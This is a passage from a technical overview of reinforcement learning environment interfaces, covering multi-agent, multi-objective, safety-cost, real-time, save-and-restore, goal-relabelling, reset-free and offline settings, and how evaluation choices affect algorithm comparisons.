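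Gallici and colleagues removed the large buffer. Their Q-learning algorithm, PQN, trains on the latest steps from many copies of the environment and rescales the values inside the network to keep learning stable. On ten Atari games, it scored higher than PPO and trained in one hour instead of 2.5. In Craftax, it reached 16% of the maximum score, compared with 15.3% for PPO, in about the same time. In a separate test, a variant of PQN with a buffer of a million steps reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train.

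*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) keeps the buffer but makes only two to eight updates for every 128 to 4,096 new steps, each using a large batch of 32,768 stored steps. The algorithm also predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of just their average. It solved a range of tasks from HumanoidBench, a suite with a simulated humanoid, in under three hours on one GPU. Earlier algorithms had failed many of the suite's tasks after 48 hours. FastTD3 also learned to walk faster than PPO in Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground, particularly on rough ground, although the results average only three runs. For MuJoCo Playground, the researchers first had to modify a wrapper that didn't save the last observation before a reset.

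In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) then trained two humanoid robots with FastTD3 and a similar version of SAC. Training took 15 minutes on one consumer GPU with either algorithm and was significantly faster than with PPO, which struggled when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) also made SAC work, using 8,192 copies of the environment and seven types of robot. They traced much of SAC's earlier failure to the interface. Isaac Lab can declare action limits far wider than a robot needs, and SAC spreads its early exploration across the whole declared range. By default, the environment also returns the observation from after a reset, which gives SAC the wrong next state when an episode times out. After they corrected both problems and used rewards from several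 steps in each target, SAC matched PPO's return on four-legged robots and exceeded it on humanoids. However, SAC remained slower than PPO, and it made 200 network updates per round compared with PPO's 20.

The two groups may have got different results on speed because their rewards and settings differed. Seo and colleagues designed simpler rewards and tuned their algorithms for fast training, while Sabatini and colleagues kept the rewards that other researchers had designed for PPO. *QTOP* (2026) reports that PPO is still the most common choice for massively parallel training because it is stable and has highly optimised implementations.

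In the *FastTD3* experiments, a humanoid trained by PPO with a reward tuned for PPO walked naturally, but one trained by FastTD3 with the same reward made abrupt arm movements. With stronger penalties, the FastTD3 humanoid walked smoothly, but PPO learned slowly and its humanoid walked too slowly to be useful. An environment's reward can therefore favour the algorithm that the environment's developers used when they designed the task, even if every algorithm receives the same data format and number of steps.

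## What one agent, one reward and one clock leave out

Each copy in a vectorised environment has one agent and one reward per step, and the task doesn't change until the next call. This suits Mountain Car but not a card game, a robot that has to keep away from people, or a video game that continues while the player thinks. Researchers have built extensions for all of these cases, but they are somewhat less compatible with existing algorithms and tools.

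### Several players and one `step`

In chess, the position White sees next depends on Black's reply as well as White's own move. An environment can build a fixed opponent into `step`, but then only one player learns. It can also let successive calls control White and Black alternately. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) points out that this doesn't scale beyond two players, because players may join, drop out or change the order of play, as when someone plays a reverse card in Uno.

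The most common way to support several agents was to have them all act at once. `step` takes a dictionary with one action per agent and returns dictionaries of observations and rewards. In chess, this means the waiting player has to send a dummy action. When an agent dies mid-game, the data change size and the learning code has to handle the change. OpenSpiel, a library of board and card games, instead represents a game as a tree of all possible sequences of moves. Terry and colleagues found OpenSpiel's interface too complicated for beginners, and it didn't support continuous actions.

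PettingZoo's main interface lets the agents act one at a time. In its original form, the loop looks like this:

```
env.reset()
for agent in env.agent_iter():
    obs, reward, done, info = env.last()
    env.step(choose(agent, obs))
```

`agent_iter` gives the next agent to act, so the environment keeps track of the order of play and who is still in the game. `step` no longer returns anything. White's reward may depend on Black's reply, so `last` returns it at the start of White's next turn.

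PettingZoo also has a parallel interface, which works like the dictionary design. It makes fewer Python calls, which helps because the turn-by-turn interface becomes slow with significantly more than 10,000 agents. Terry and colleagues prove that every turn-by-turn game has an equivalent simultaneous game and vice versa, so their argument for turns is about which mistakes programmers are likely to make.

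One of their examples is Pursuit, in which eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders on a grid. Each pursuer that contributes to a capture earns 5 points. On every step, the pursuers moved, then the evaders moved at random, and then the program checked for captures, so an evader could escape after the pursuers had moved into position to capture it. The pursuers' rewards therefore had a random part that they couldn't control, which was hard to notice because each agent received only a total. Swapping two lines of code fixed the problem. Agents then earned 22% more reward on average with Ape-X DQN, a distributed version of DQN, and 16% more with PPO. Some of that gain may reflect an easier task, since the evaders had lost a chance to escape.

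The other example is Cleanup, in which agents must clean a river so that apples grow. Each agent fires a cleaning beam that stops at the first dirty tile. If two agents fire on the same step, the program handles agent 1 first. In one arrangement, agent 1 cleans the near tile and agent 2's beam passes over it to clean the far one. If they swap numbers, the far tile stays dirty. Agent 2 also acts on an observation that is out of date by the time its beam fires. Nobody noticed this for years. If different algorithms control the two agents, the numbering could favour one of them.

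When agents take turns, agent 2 receives a new observation after agent 1 has acted. This rules out such errors only if the environment carries out each action immediately, although Terry and colleagues argue that it rules them out entirely. In rock-paper-scissors, the environment has to hide the first player's choice until the second has chosen. If an environment stores actions and resolves them together, the result can again depend on the order in which it handles them.

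A single-agent algorithm needs an adapter to use either PettingZoo interface. The adapter might train a separate policy for each player or one shared policy, and the results may differ. Each player's environment includes the other players, so it changes as they learn. A comparison of PPO and DQN on a PettingZoo game therefore has to specify the adapter and the opponents as well as the game.

### Rewards that don't fit in one number

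In Gymnasium's HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot receives a bonus for speed minus a penalty for effort. MO-Gymnasium returns the two terms separately. According to the Farama Foundation, its calls are the same as Gymnasium's except that the reward is an array. In the mathematical model, only the reward function changes. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) defines it as

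**R**: S × A × S → ℝᵈ, with d ≥ 2

where d is the number of objectives.

Most training algorithms still need a single reward value, which the `LinearReward` wrapper computes by multiplying each term by a weight and adding the results. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a speed bonus of 5 and an effort penalty of −2 give 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6.

Some preferences don't correspond to any choice of weights. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Someone who needs a reasonable result on both would choose (4, 4). With weights w and 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never scores highest. An algorithm that receives the reward vector can use another rule, such as maximising the smaller of the two returns.

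Using vector rewards also affects other tools. The Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* lists separate multi-objective versions of the vectorised environment and of the wrappers for normalising and clipping rewards. *MOMAland* (2024) combines several agents with several objectives. PettingZoo's wrappers work with it only if they don't modify the reward vectors. MOMAland has its own wrappers that reduce a task to PettingZoo's format by weighting the objectives, or to MO-Gymnasium's by treating all the agents as one. GPU simulation also needed separate work. MuJoCo Playground was fast but supported only one objective, while *MO-Playground* (2026) combines GPU simulation with vector rewards.

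### Costs with a limit

Safety researchers often want to limit harm instead of trading it against reward, so Safety Gym, a set of tasks built on Gym, provides a cost signal separate from the reward. In one task that *Safe CoR* (2024) describes, a robot must reach a goal without entering any of eight hazard areas. *Safety-Gymnasium*, a newer suite by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), also separates cost from reward. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), its costs cover touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit.

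The usual aim is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d. A single score, return − λ × cost, hides this limit in the weight λ. Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | **21** | 5 | −15 |
| B | 18 | 10 | 17 | **13** | 8 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

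Each policy scores highest for one value of λ. If the limit on cost is 25, policy A is unacceptable and B is the best of the others. If the limit is 5, only C is acceptable. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but readers can apply their own if they have both numbers, which they cannot recover from the combined score alone.

Even with a separate cost, researchers can disagree about what to limit. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a total budget suits quantities such as fuel but not strain on a joint, which matters at every moment. In their model, each violation reduces the probability of continuing. With exponential continuation, a run with a total cost of G survives with probability e^(−λG), where λ now sets how quickly survival falls. Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in every run, and another has a cost of 100 in one run out of ten and none in the rest. Both have an average cost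 of 10, so they are equally safe under a cost budget. But with λ = 0.1, the average survival probability is 37% for the first policy and 90% for the second.

An environment can put the cost in `info`, which keeps the five return values but lets an ordinary algorithm ignore the cost. A sixth return value would be harder to overlook, but it would break existing training loops, as the earlier change from four values to five did.

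### A score that the agent never sees

A cost signal helps only with harms that the environment reports to the agent. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) test what happens when the reward leaves out something that matters. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them as small two-dimensional grids with obstacles, where an agent moves left, right, up or down. The agent receives the reward but never the separate performance measure that the researcher computes.

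Suppose an agent loses one point per move on the way to a goal, and the shortest route pushes a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. The short route takes 8 moves and returns −8, while a detour takes 10 and returns −10. If the hidden measure subtracts another 20 for the trapped box, the short route scores −28 and the detour still scores −10. An algorithm that maximises reward more successfully will therefore rank lower on the hidden measure. This isn't necessarily a flaw in its optimisation, since its data included no penalty for trapping the box.

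`step` has no place for such a measure. It can't be part of the observation or the reward, and even `info` is risky because training code can read it. The researcher has to collect it through a separate call that the training program doesn't use. Ordinary learning curves plot the reward, so they won't show the difference.

### A clock that keeps running

A game that runs at 60 frames per second shows a new frame every 16.7 milliseconds, so a policy that needs 200 milliseconds to choose an action misses about 12 frames. Under `step` it misses none, because the simulation advances only when `step` is called. A benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether a policy is fast enough for real-time use. The benchmark games in *Faynt* (2026), which trains agents for the fighting game Melee, wait for both players to respond. In live play, the standard version of the agents' code was too slow on every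 GPU the researchers tested, so they had to optimise it.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which the agent has exactly one time step to choose an action while the environment carries out the previous one. The best choice depends on which action is already under way, so the policy receives the pair (s, a) instead of the state s alone.

A wrapper can reproduce a one-step action delay with an ordinary `step` call by carrying out the stored action and storing the new one for the next call. In the three-cell corridor, if the stored action at the start is "left", the agent wastes one move and the best possible return falls from −2 to −3.

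SAC performed worse with this delay on simulated robots. Ramstedt and Pal explain that an action now affects the reward one step later, so SAC needs two updates to learn an effect that took one without the delay. Their algorithm, RTAC, builds the delay into its update and learned much faster than SAC under the same delay. On four of six tasks it also outperformed SAC without the delay, though they suspect this came from using one network for both the policy and the values.

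Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, ran Game Boy and Atari games at about their normal speed, with a no-op whenever the agent had no action ready. They separate the resulting losses into those from learning, inaction and delay. If a single process needs 12 frames per decision, the game receives a no-op on most frames. Twelve processes with staggered starts can supply an action on every frame, but each action is still based on a screen that is 12 frames old.

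Extra hardware therefore removes the inaction but not the delay. The delay does less harm in predictable games. An agent that can predict each next frame with 99% probability will be right about 12 frames in a row 89% of the time (0.99¹²). Staggered agents surpassed human scores in the predictable game Krull despite a significant delay, but had trouble in Boxing, where the opponent behaves randomly. In Tetris, agents with a million or more parameters did no better than random play if they used a single process. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead changes the network, adding shortcuts between layers and a record of past inputs. This worked well when each layer was fast, but less well with slower layers or more complex games.

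Physical robots face the same problem. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds. Raising the time to compute an action to 60 milliseconds made the arm jittery and its performance much worse.

### Making delays repeatable

When an environment runs on a live clock, scores depend on the computer. One solution is to pause the simulator while the policy computes, then advance it by the measured delay before the new action takes effect. The policy's speed still affects the score, but the simulator's slowness no longer does. *Reflex* (2026) and *Roboclock* (2026) both use this method for robots. *Roboclock* also saves and restores the simulator's state, which the basic interface doesn't support.

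*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures time in tokens, the pieces of text a language model generates. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens and uses a default action if the agent hasn't answered. When the allowance fell from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the average score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 for an agent that planned at length, and from 0.90 to 0.58 for one that ran a fast and a slow model in parallel. Token counts don't depend on the hardware, but Wen and colleagues warn that comparing different models this way may be unfair, partly because models divide text into tokens differently.

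Which agent ranks higher can depend on whether the environment pauses while the agent chooses an action. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game, including Tetris and Snake. GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions, takes about half a second. When the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone wasn't enough to do well, since another model that responded in under half a second scored only 1.65.

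In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran the same 100 small games at several speeds. GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning setting, solved 9% of them live, 57% at one sixty-fourth of normal speed and 75% when the games paused while it thought. Raising the reasoning setting from low to very high improved its success rate from 58% to 66% on versions they built that don't require quick reactions, but only from 8% to 9% on the live games. A benchmark that pauses while the model thinks therefore gives developers a reason to make models think longer, even when this barely helps in live play.

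When the environment waits for the agent, the agent has no need to learn how long to think, because it can always choose the longest plan. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make this choice while the game kept running. In games such as Pac-Man, a small network chooses a planning time of one to four frames, and a fast policy controls the game until the plan is ready. This beat every fixed planning time across five games. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained agents to adjust their reasoning to the time available in Frogger and Snake. They earned on average 33% more reward than the strongest alternative on familiar tasks and 55% more on unfamiliar ones.

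### A small core or a richer standard

Gymnasium keeps its core small and leaves other cases to separate libraries such as PettingZoo, so someone who wants to test an algorithm on Mountain Car doesn't have to learn about agent names, objective weights or default actions. But one or several agents, one or several rewards, and a stopped or running clock make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and each may need its own wrappers and training code.

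*Unified Distributed Environment* (La, Muralidhara and colleagues, 2022) describes a richer standard from Amazon Web Services. Its calls use dictionaries with an entry for each agent, even when there is only one. A vector reward could similarly have length one, so a rich interface can represent all the simple tasks. The extra structure need not make learning worse. La and colleagues trained DDPG, PPO and SAC on three Gym tasks, with five seeds each, and found similar learning curves with and without their interface.

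But a richer format doesn't make the algorithms more general. Q-learning, for example, still needs a way to order vectors before it can choose an action. La and colleagues also provide a wrapper that presents their environments as Gym environments, but using it brings back the restriction to one agent. Their standard has limits too, since its server waits for every agent's action before it calls `step`.

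The small core seems better for comparing algorithms, as long as researchers report how they converted a task to fit it. A rich standard would move many of these conversions into the algorithms' adapters, where they might be harder to notice. The clock is the hardest case for both designs. Extra agents and rewards mostly change the data that pass through the calls, but with a live clock, the training program no longer controls when time passes. Riemer and colleagues conclude that a real-time environment has to run in its own process so that the agent cannot delay it.

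## Which algorithms need more than reset and step

Q-learning and PPO start each episode with `reset` and learn from the results of `step`. A tree search has to try several actions from the same state, but `step` only moves the task forward. Other methods need the reward for something that didn't happen, or have to work without `reset`. If a results table mixes these methods, some of the differences in score may come from the access each method had to the environment.

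### Returning to a saved state

ALE, the interface to Atari games, has had two additional commands from the start. One saves everything about the current game, including the console's memory and registers, and the other restores it. A program can therefore try an action, check the result, then return to the saved point and try another.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* used these commands for a separate planning track, in which algorithms search for good actions with the emulator as a perfect model of the game. This is still difficult. With 18 actions and 60 frames per second, there are 18⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁵ ways to play one second. Breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of a given length before any longer ones, could look only about a third of a second ahead. UCT, a search that spends more of its simulations on promising branches, usually did much better:

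| Game | Best learning algorithm | Breadth-first search | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 2,136 | 290,700 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 288 | 5,132 |
| Boxing | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 1,324 | 12,860 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 0 | 22,610 |

At least one of the searches beat the learning algorithms and simple baselines on 49 of 55 games. Four of the six exceptions, including Montezuma's Revenge, have rare rewards that require long-term planning. But UCT took about 15 seconds to choose each action, so a five-minute game with 3,600 actions took about 15 hours. The learning algorithms trained for 5,000 episodes without a model of the game, and the paper shows their scores beside the search results only for reference.

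In 2017, Machado and colleagues found that almost all successful planning in ALE still used the emulator as the model. Learned models accumulated errors and ran more slowly than the emulator. DeepMind's MuZero later planned with a model it had learned from ordinary game steps, so planning doesn't always require a save command.

Gymnasium's basic interface has no command for saving and restoring a game's state. In a deterministic game, a program can get the same effect by calling `reset` and replaying its earlier actions, but this is slow. The Brute exploited this repeatability. Sticky actions remove it by making the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of taking the new one. However, if a saved state includes the random-number generator, a planner can still find out in advance when the game will ignore its action.

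Wrappers also keep state outside the emulator, so a program that restores only the emulator leaves that state unchanged. The step counter in a time-limit wrapper still includes steps from the abandoned attempt, and a frame stack, which stores past images, mixes images from two histories.

### Go-Explore with and without restoring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, which uses saved simulator states to explore games where an agent has to do many things right before it earns any reward. Ordinary algorithms mix random actions into the whole episode, so they often fail on the way back to a promising state. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar ones into *cells*. It repeatedly picks a cell, restores the simulator to the state saved for that cell, takes up to 100 random actions and adds any new cells to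 the archive.

The first phase produces good sequences of actions but no policy, so a second phase trains a policy with the sequences as demonstrations and sticky actions turned on. The final test also uses sticky actions and never restores a saved state, so readers can't tell from the score alone that training relied on saved states.

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that never restores the simulator. It trains a policy to return to a chosen cell and then explores from there.

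| Method | Restores the simulator | Hand-designed features | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | – | – | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game features | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, policy-based | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The game features include the room number and the player's position. With these features, the version that restores the simulator scored about 18 times as much as the policy-based version on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. These ratios overstate the benefit of restoring, because the policy-based version was still improving when its training ended. Adding the features to the restoring version made an even larger difference, multiplying its scores by about 40 on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 on Pitfall.

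Go-Explore also solved a simulated task in which a robot arm has to put an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An algorithm that used the same cells as Go-Explore and gave the agent bonuses for reaching new ones also found none, although it trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. The cells for this task used the simulator's internal state, including whether the gripper was touching the object. A real robot would need sensors to get that information, and nobody can restore a real robot to a saved state.

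### Reward and termination rules as functions

Model-based algorithms learn to predict the next state, then use imagined steps for planning or training. For each imagined step, they also need the reward and whether the episode would have ended. `step` returns this information only for real steps, so the algorithm must learn to predict it or a researcher must supply the rules as code. MBPO, which trains a policy on short imagined runs, needs a learned or coded termination rule on Hopper. Without one, the imagined robot could keep collecting rewards after a fall.

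Giving an agent the environment's rules can make a comparison unfair. In Lifelong Hopper and Lifelong Ant, the target speed changes while the robot keeps running. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planning agents in the original experiments received the current reward function. So they could evaluate their plans against the new target immediately. An agent that receives only rewards from `step` would first have to discover that the target had changed.

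FuncEnv, Gymnasium's secondary interface, divides an environment into five functions. For the three-cell corridor they look like this, in simplified form:

```
initial()           = 0
transition(s, a)    = min(s + 1, 2) if a is right, max(s - 1, 0) if a is left
observation(s)      = s
reward(s, a, s2)    = -1
terminal(s)         = (s == 2)
```

The program that calls these functions keeps track of the state, so it can save a state by storing the value of `s` and restore it by passing that value again. A planner in cell 1 can call `transition(1, left)` and `transition(1, right)` and compare the results. A model-based algorithm can use `reward` and `terminal` as they are and learn only the transitions. According to Towers and colleagues, the separate functions also make it easier to run an environment on a GPU with JAX.

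FuncEnv doesn't support every method. Value iteration, a classic planning algorithm, averages over all possible next states, so it needs their probabilities, but `transition` returns only one. Existing programs such as the Atari emulator also aren't divided into these functions.

The SeparableEnv class from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, provides a less thorough separation. Its `step` calls separate functions for the observation, the reward and the two end-of-episode flags, as *Additional Interfaces* documents. A program can recompute the reward for another observation, but the class has no transition function for trying an action from an arbitrary state. This design could suit physical equipment, which is hard to return to an exact earlier state.

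### Rewards for goals the agent didn't pursue

In many robot tasks, the goal changes from one episode to the next. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes the Fetch tasks, which give a reward of 0 when the gripper or object is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never reaches the target, so nearly all its rewards are −1 and it has little to learn from.

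*Hindsight experience replay* gets more out of these failures. It takes a stored step and replaces the goal with a position that the arm reached later in the same episode. Let φ(s) be the position achieved in state s. The new goal and reward are:

g′ = φ(s_{t+k})

r′ = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, g′)

Suppose the target is 30 centimetres away and three moves take the gripper to 4, 8 and 12 centimetres. Each move earns a reward of −1. If the algorithm replaces the target with 12 centimetres, the rewards become −1, 0 and 0, and the failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching 12 centimetres. *PlanGAN* (2020) explains that the algorithm can reuse each step because the goal affects which action the agent chooses but not what the action does.

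The method needs the achieved position and the reward for another goal, which `step` doesn't ordinarily provide. *MHER* (2021) states that it assumes φ is available. Plappert and colleagues designed an interface called GoalEnv that provides both the position and the reward. Its observation is a Dict with the entries `observation`, `desired_goal` and `achieved_goal`, and its `compute_reward` function calculates the reward for any pair of achieved and desired goals. For the actual goal, the function must return the same reward as `step`.

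Plappert and colleagues tested DDPG with and without hindsight replay, using five seeds each. Both versions solved the easiest Fetch task, but hindsight replay was clearly better on the other three. On tasks with a robot hand, plain DDPG often learned nothing. Hindsight replay worked best with the 0 or −1 reward, while plain DDPG usually learned more easily from a reward based on the distance to the goal. A benchmark with only one type of reward would therefore favour one of the two methods.

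Both versions take the same number of environment steps, and the step count doesn't include the recomputed rewards. Leaving them out seems a fair advantage if the reward is a simple distance test that any user could write, but it is harder to justify if the reward comes from a person or an expensive measurement.

Changing the goal can also change where an episode ends. *A tale of two goals* (2025) notes that reaching the goal ends some tasks, while in others, such as balancing a pole, the agent has to stay at the goal. If the algorithm changes the reward but not the termination flag, it may use the wrong training target. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* therefore also includes `compute_terminated`, and its source code has a matching function for truncation.

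Hindsight replay can also mislead an agent when actions have random outcomes. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight, this action always appears to reach the goal, although it is useless for reaching any particular one. They hadn't seen this problem in practice.

According to CERN's *More Optimization Interfaces*, GoalEnv has moved from the core library to a separate robotics package. Ordinary algorithms can still train on its tasks through a wrapper that joins the observation and the desired goal into one array.

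### Learning without free resets

In a simulator, `reset` takes almost no effort, but with a real robot, somebody may have to put a mug back on the table after each attempt. A *continuing task* has no episodes, and researchers usually measure performance by the average reward per step. The standard calls can represent such a task with a single `reset` and flags that stay false, but many algorithms still need changes. REINFORCE, for example, learns only after an episode ends. Meinert and colleagues also mention Never Give Up, an exploration algorithm that clears part of its memory at the start of each episode.

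Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, model rare resets with a probability ε that the agent returns to a starting state on any given step:

p̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε)p(s′ | s, a) + εμ(s′)

Here p is the ordinary distribution of the next state and μ is the distribution of starting states. A reset happens every 1/ε steps on average. Common benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, while EARL, the suite Sharma and colleagues built, resets every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task.

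The first experiment trained SAC on a running cheetah and a swimming fish, and lengthened the time between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. Performance became much worse on both tasks. Leaving the next state's value out of every thousandth training target largely fixed this for the cheetah. The same formula gives wrong values at time limits, but here it kept errors from passing through very long chains of estimates. It didn't help the fish, which has to swim away from its target before it can practise reaching it again.

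The table shows how well the final policies did on EARL's six tasks. A perfect score is 1 on the first three, and the score on the other three is the sum of rewards.

| Task | Ordinary algorithm, rare resets | Best reset-free method | Ordinary algorithm, frequent resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Close a door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
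| Use kitchen objects | −2,705 | −2,639 | 1,204 |
| Pick up a light bulb | −239 | 729 | 2,029 |
| Walk around a pen | −1,041 | −186 | −42 |

Some reset-free methods train one policy to do the task and another to undo it. *Leave no Trace* (2017) adds a rule that stops an attempt before the agent enters a state it may not be able to leave. On one task, a more cautious setting of this rule gave nearly the same reward with 33% fewer manual resets.

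The large gap on the peg task has since closed. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reports an algorithm that matched or beat training with frequent resets on the door and peg tasks. It also notes that VaPRL, an earlier method with some of the best results in the table, needs demonstrations and a reward function it can query, so even reset-free methods can differ in what they need access to.

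The ranking also depends on when researchers measure performance. On the mug task, the ordinary algorithm with rare resets had the highest average reward during training but the worst final policy. An agent can collect reward by leaving the mug at the goal, but it then gets less practice than an agent that keeps moving the mug away. EARL reports both measures.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) removed all resets from five robot tasks, then added rare random ones and compared the results. They ran each algorithm ten times and used the best of three reset frequencies. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot, resets improved SAC's final performance by 1,384% and PPO's by only 9%. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the gains were 201% and 13%. Resets made little difference on Pusher, where the algorithms did reasonably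 well without them.

Resets help agents by getting them out of bad situations and keeping them near the starting states. Without resets, the angle of Swimmer's front segment drifted to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving values it had not been trained on. When Wan and colleagues converted each angle to the equivalent value between −π and π, SAC improved by 1,027% without resets. Much of the apparent need for resets on this task therefore came from how the environment represented angles.

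In another experiment, a fall was an ordinary step that carried a 10-point penalty and returned the robot to the start. Agents trained this way earned more on the continuing task than agents trained on the episodic version. They chose more rewarding actions even though this led to more frequent resets, because the rewards after a reset also counted.

Newer suites for continual learning also change the task during the agent's life. Forager is a small grid world where the rewards can change without notice, and in AgarCL the game continues after the agent dies and reappears. Meinert and colleagues conclude that experiments with AgarCL have mainly shown how difficult it is for current algorithms. They propose another game but haven't yet compared agents on it. They also warn that researchers often tune an algorithm over many complete lifetimes. An agent with only one life couldn't be tuned this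 way, so it may perform worse than the published score suggests.

### Learning from recorded data

D4RL, released in 2020, is a shared collection of datasets for offline learning. For Hopper, it includes separate files recorded with a random policy, a partly trained one and an expert. The files use the same array names for observations, actions, rewards and episode ends, so one loading program works for many tasks.

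Minari adds tools for recording and processing datasets, and an online repository from which researchers can download them. Its standard format stores the data by episode. The best corridor episode would look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Observations | 0, 1, 2 |
| Actions | right, right |
| Rewards | −1, −1 |
| Terminations | false, true |
| Truncations | false, false |

Each episode in a Minari dataset has one more observation than actions, because `reset` returns the first observation. Minari can also store the environment's settings with the data, so researchers can recreate the same environment for evaluation.

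When algorithms learn from the same recorded files, the comparison does not measure how well they explore. Researchers can still compare how well the algorithms use the data and check whether their ranking changes between recordings of random and expert behavior.

An offline algorithm can still benefit from live access to the environment during tuning. Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of the algorithm, runs each in the simulator and reports the best result. None of the versions trained on live data, but the researcher used live runs to choose among them. Someone with only a hospital's treatment records could not test the versions this way. A fair comparison would give every algorithm the same number of live evaluations, or none until the final test.

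### Access by method family

Papers that compare methods from different rows of this table should report the access each method had, along with the number of environment steps.

| Method family | Access needed for training | Are `reset` and `step` enough? | Advantage a score may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free episodic learning (Q-learning, PPO) | Real steps and frequent resets | Yes | The cost of resets outside a simulator |
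| Planning with the simulator (UCT) | Save and restore, or a transition function | Only by replaying actions in a deterministic task | A perfect model and long computation per action |
| Exploration from saved states (Go-Explore) | Save and restore | Yes for the policy-based version | Restoring during training, hand-designed features |
| Model-based learning (MBPO) | Real steps, plus rewards and endings for imagined steps | Yes, if the algorithm learns to predict both | Reward or termination rules supplied as code |
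| Hindsight relabelling | Real steps, achieved goals, and rewards and endings for other goals | No | Recomputed rewards |
| Reset-free and continuing learning | Real steps and few or no resets | Yes | Occasional resets, demonstrations, tuning over many lifetimes |
| Offline learning | Recorded data | Not needed for training | Live runs used to choose settings |

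## How scores become a comparison of algorithms

Suppose a researcher wants to show that algorithm A is better than algorithm B, and both have the same access to the same environments. The interface supplies the rewards that make up a score, but it doesn't specify the evaluation protocol. The researcher has to decide how long to train, how to choose each algorithm's settings, how many times to repeat the training, and how to combine scores from different tasks. Each of these choices can change which algorithm scores higher.

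### Frames instead of episodes

In the first ALE experiments, every agent trained for the same number of episodes. Machado and colleagues point out that this favours algorithms that learn early, because better play makes episodes longer in many games. If algorithm A's episodes last 2,000 frames and algorithm B's last 500, another 1,000 episodes give A two million frames and B only half a million. Machado and colleagues recommend measuring training in frames, including skipped ones, and letting the last episode finish.

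Researchers also have to decide which part of a run to score. In the game Centipede, Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early and then lost it, while DQN's scores peaked much lower but were more stable. Sarsa(λ) looks better if researchers report the best policy found during training, or the area under the learning curve. Machado and colleagues instead recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, which shows both fast learning and a later collapse.

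This method scores the agent while it is still exploring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) distinguishes this view, which counts rewards during learning, from one that considers only the final policy. Someone who trains in a simulator and then deploys a fixed policy may reasonably prefer a separate test after training.

Reporting the best of several evaluations tends to overstate an agent's performance. If an agent's true average is 100 and each of ten evaluations has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest result will be about 115 on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this affected a published ranking. On Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games, the algorithm CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER,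 but CURL's published result used the maximum of several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

### What became of Gym's scoreboards

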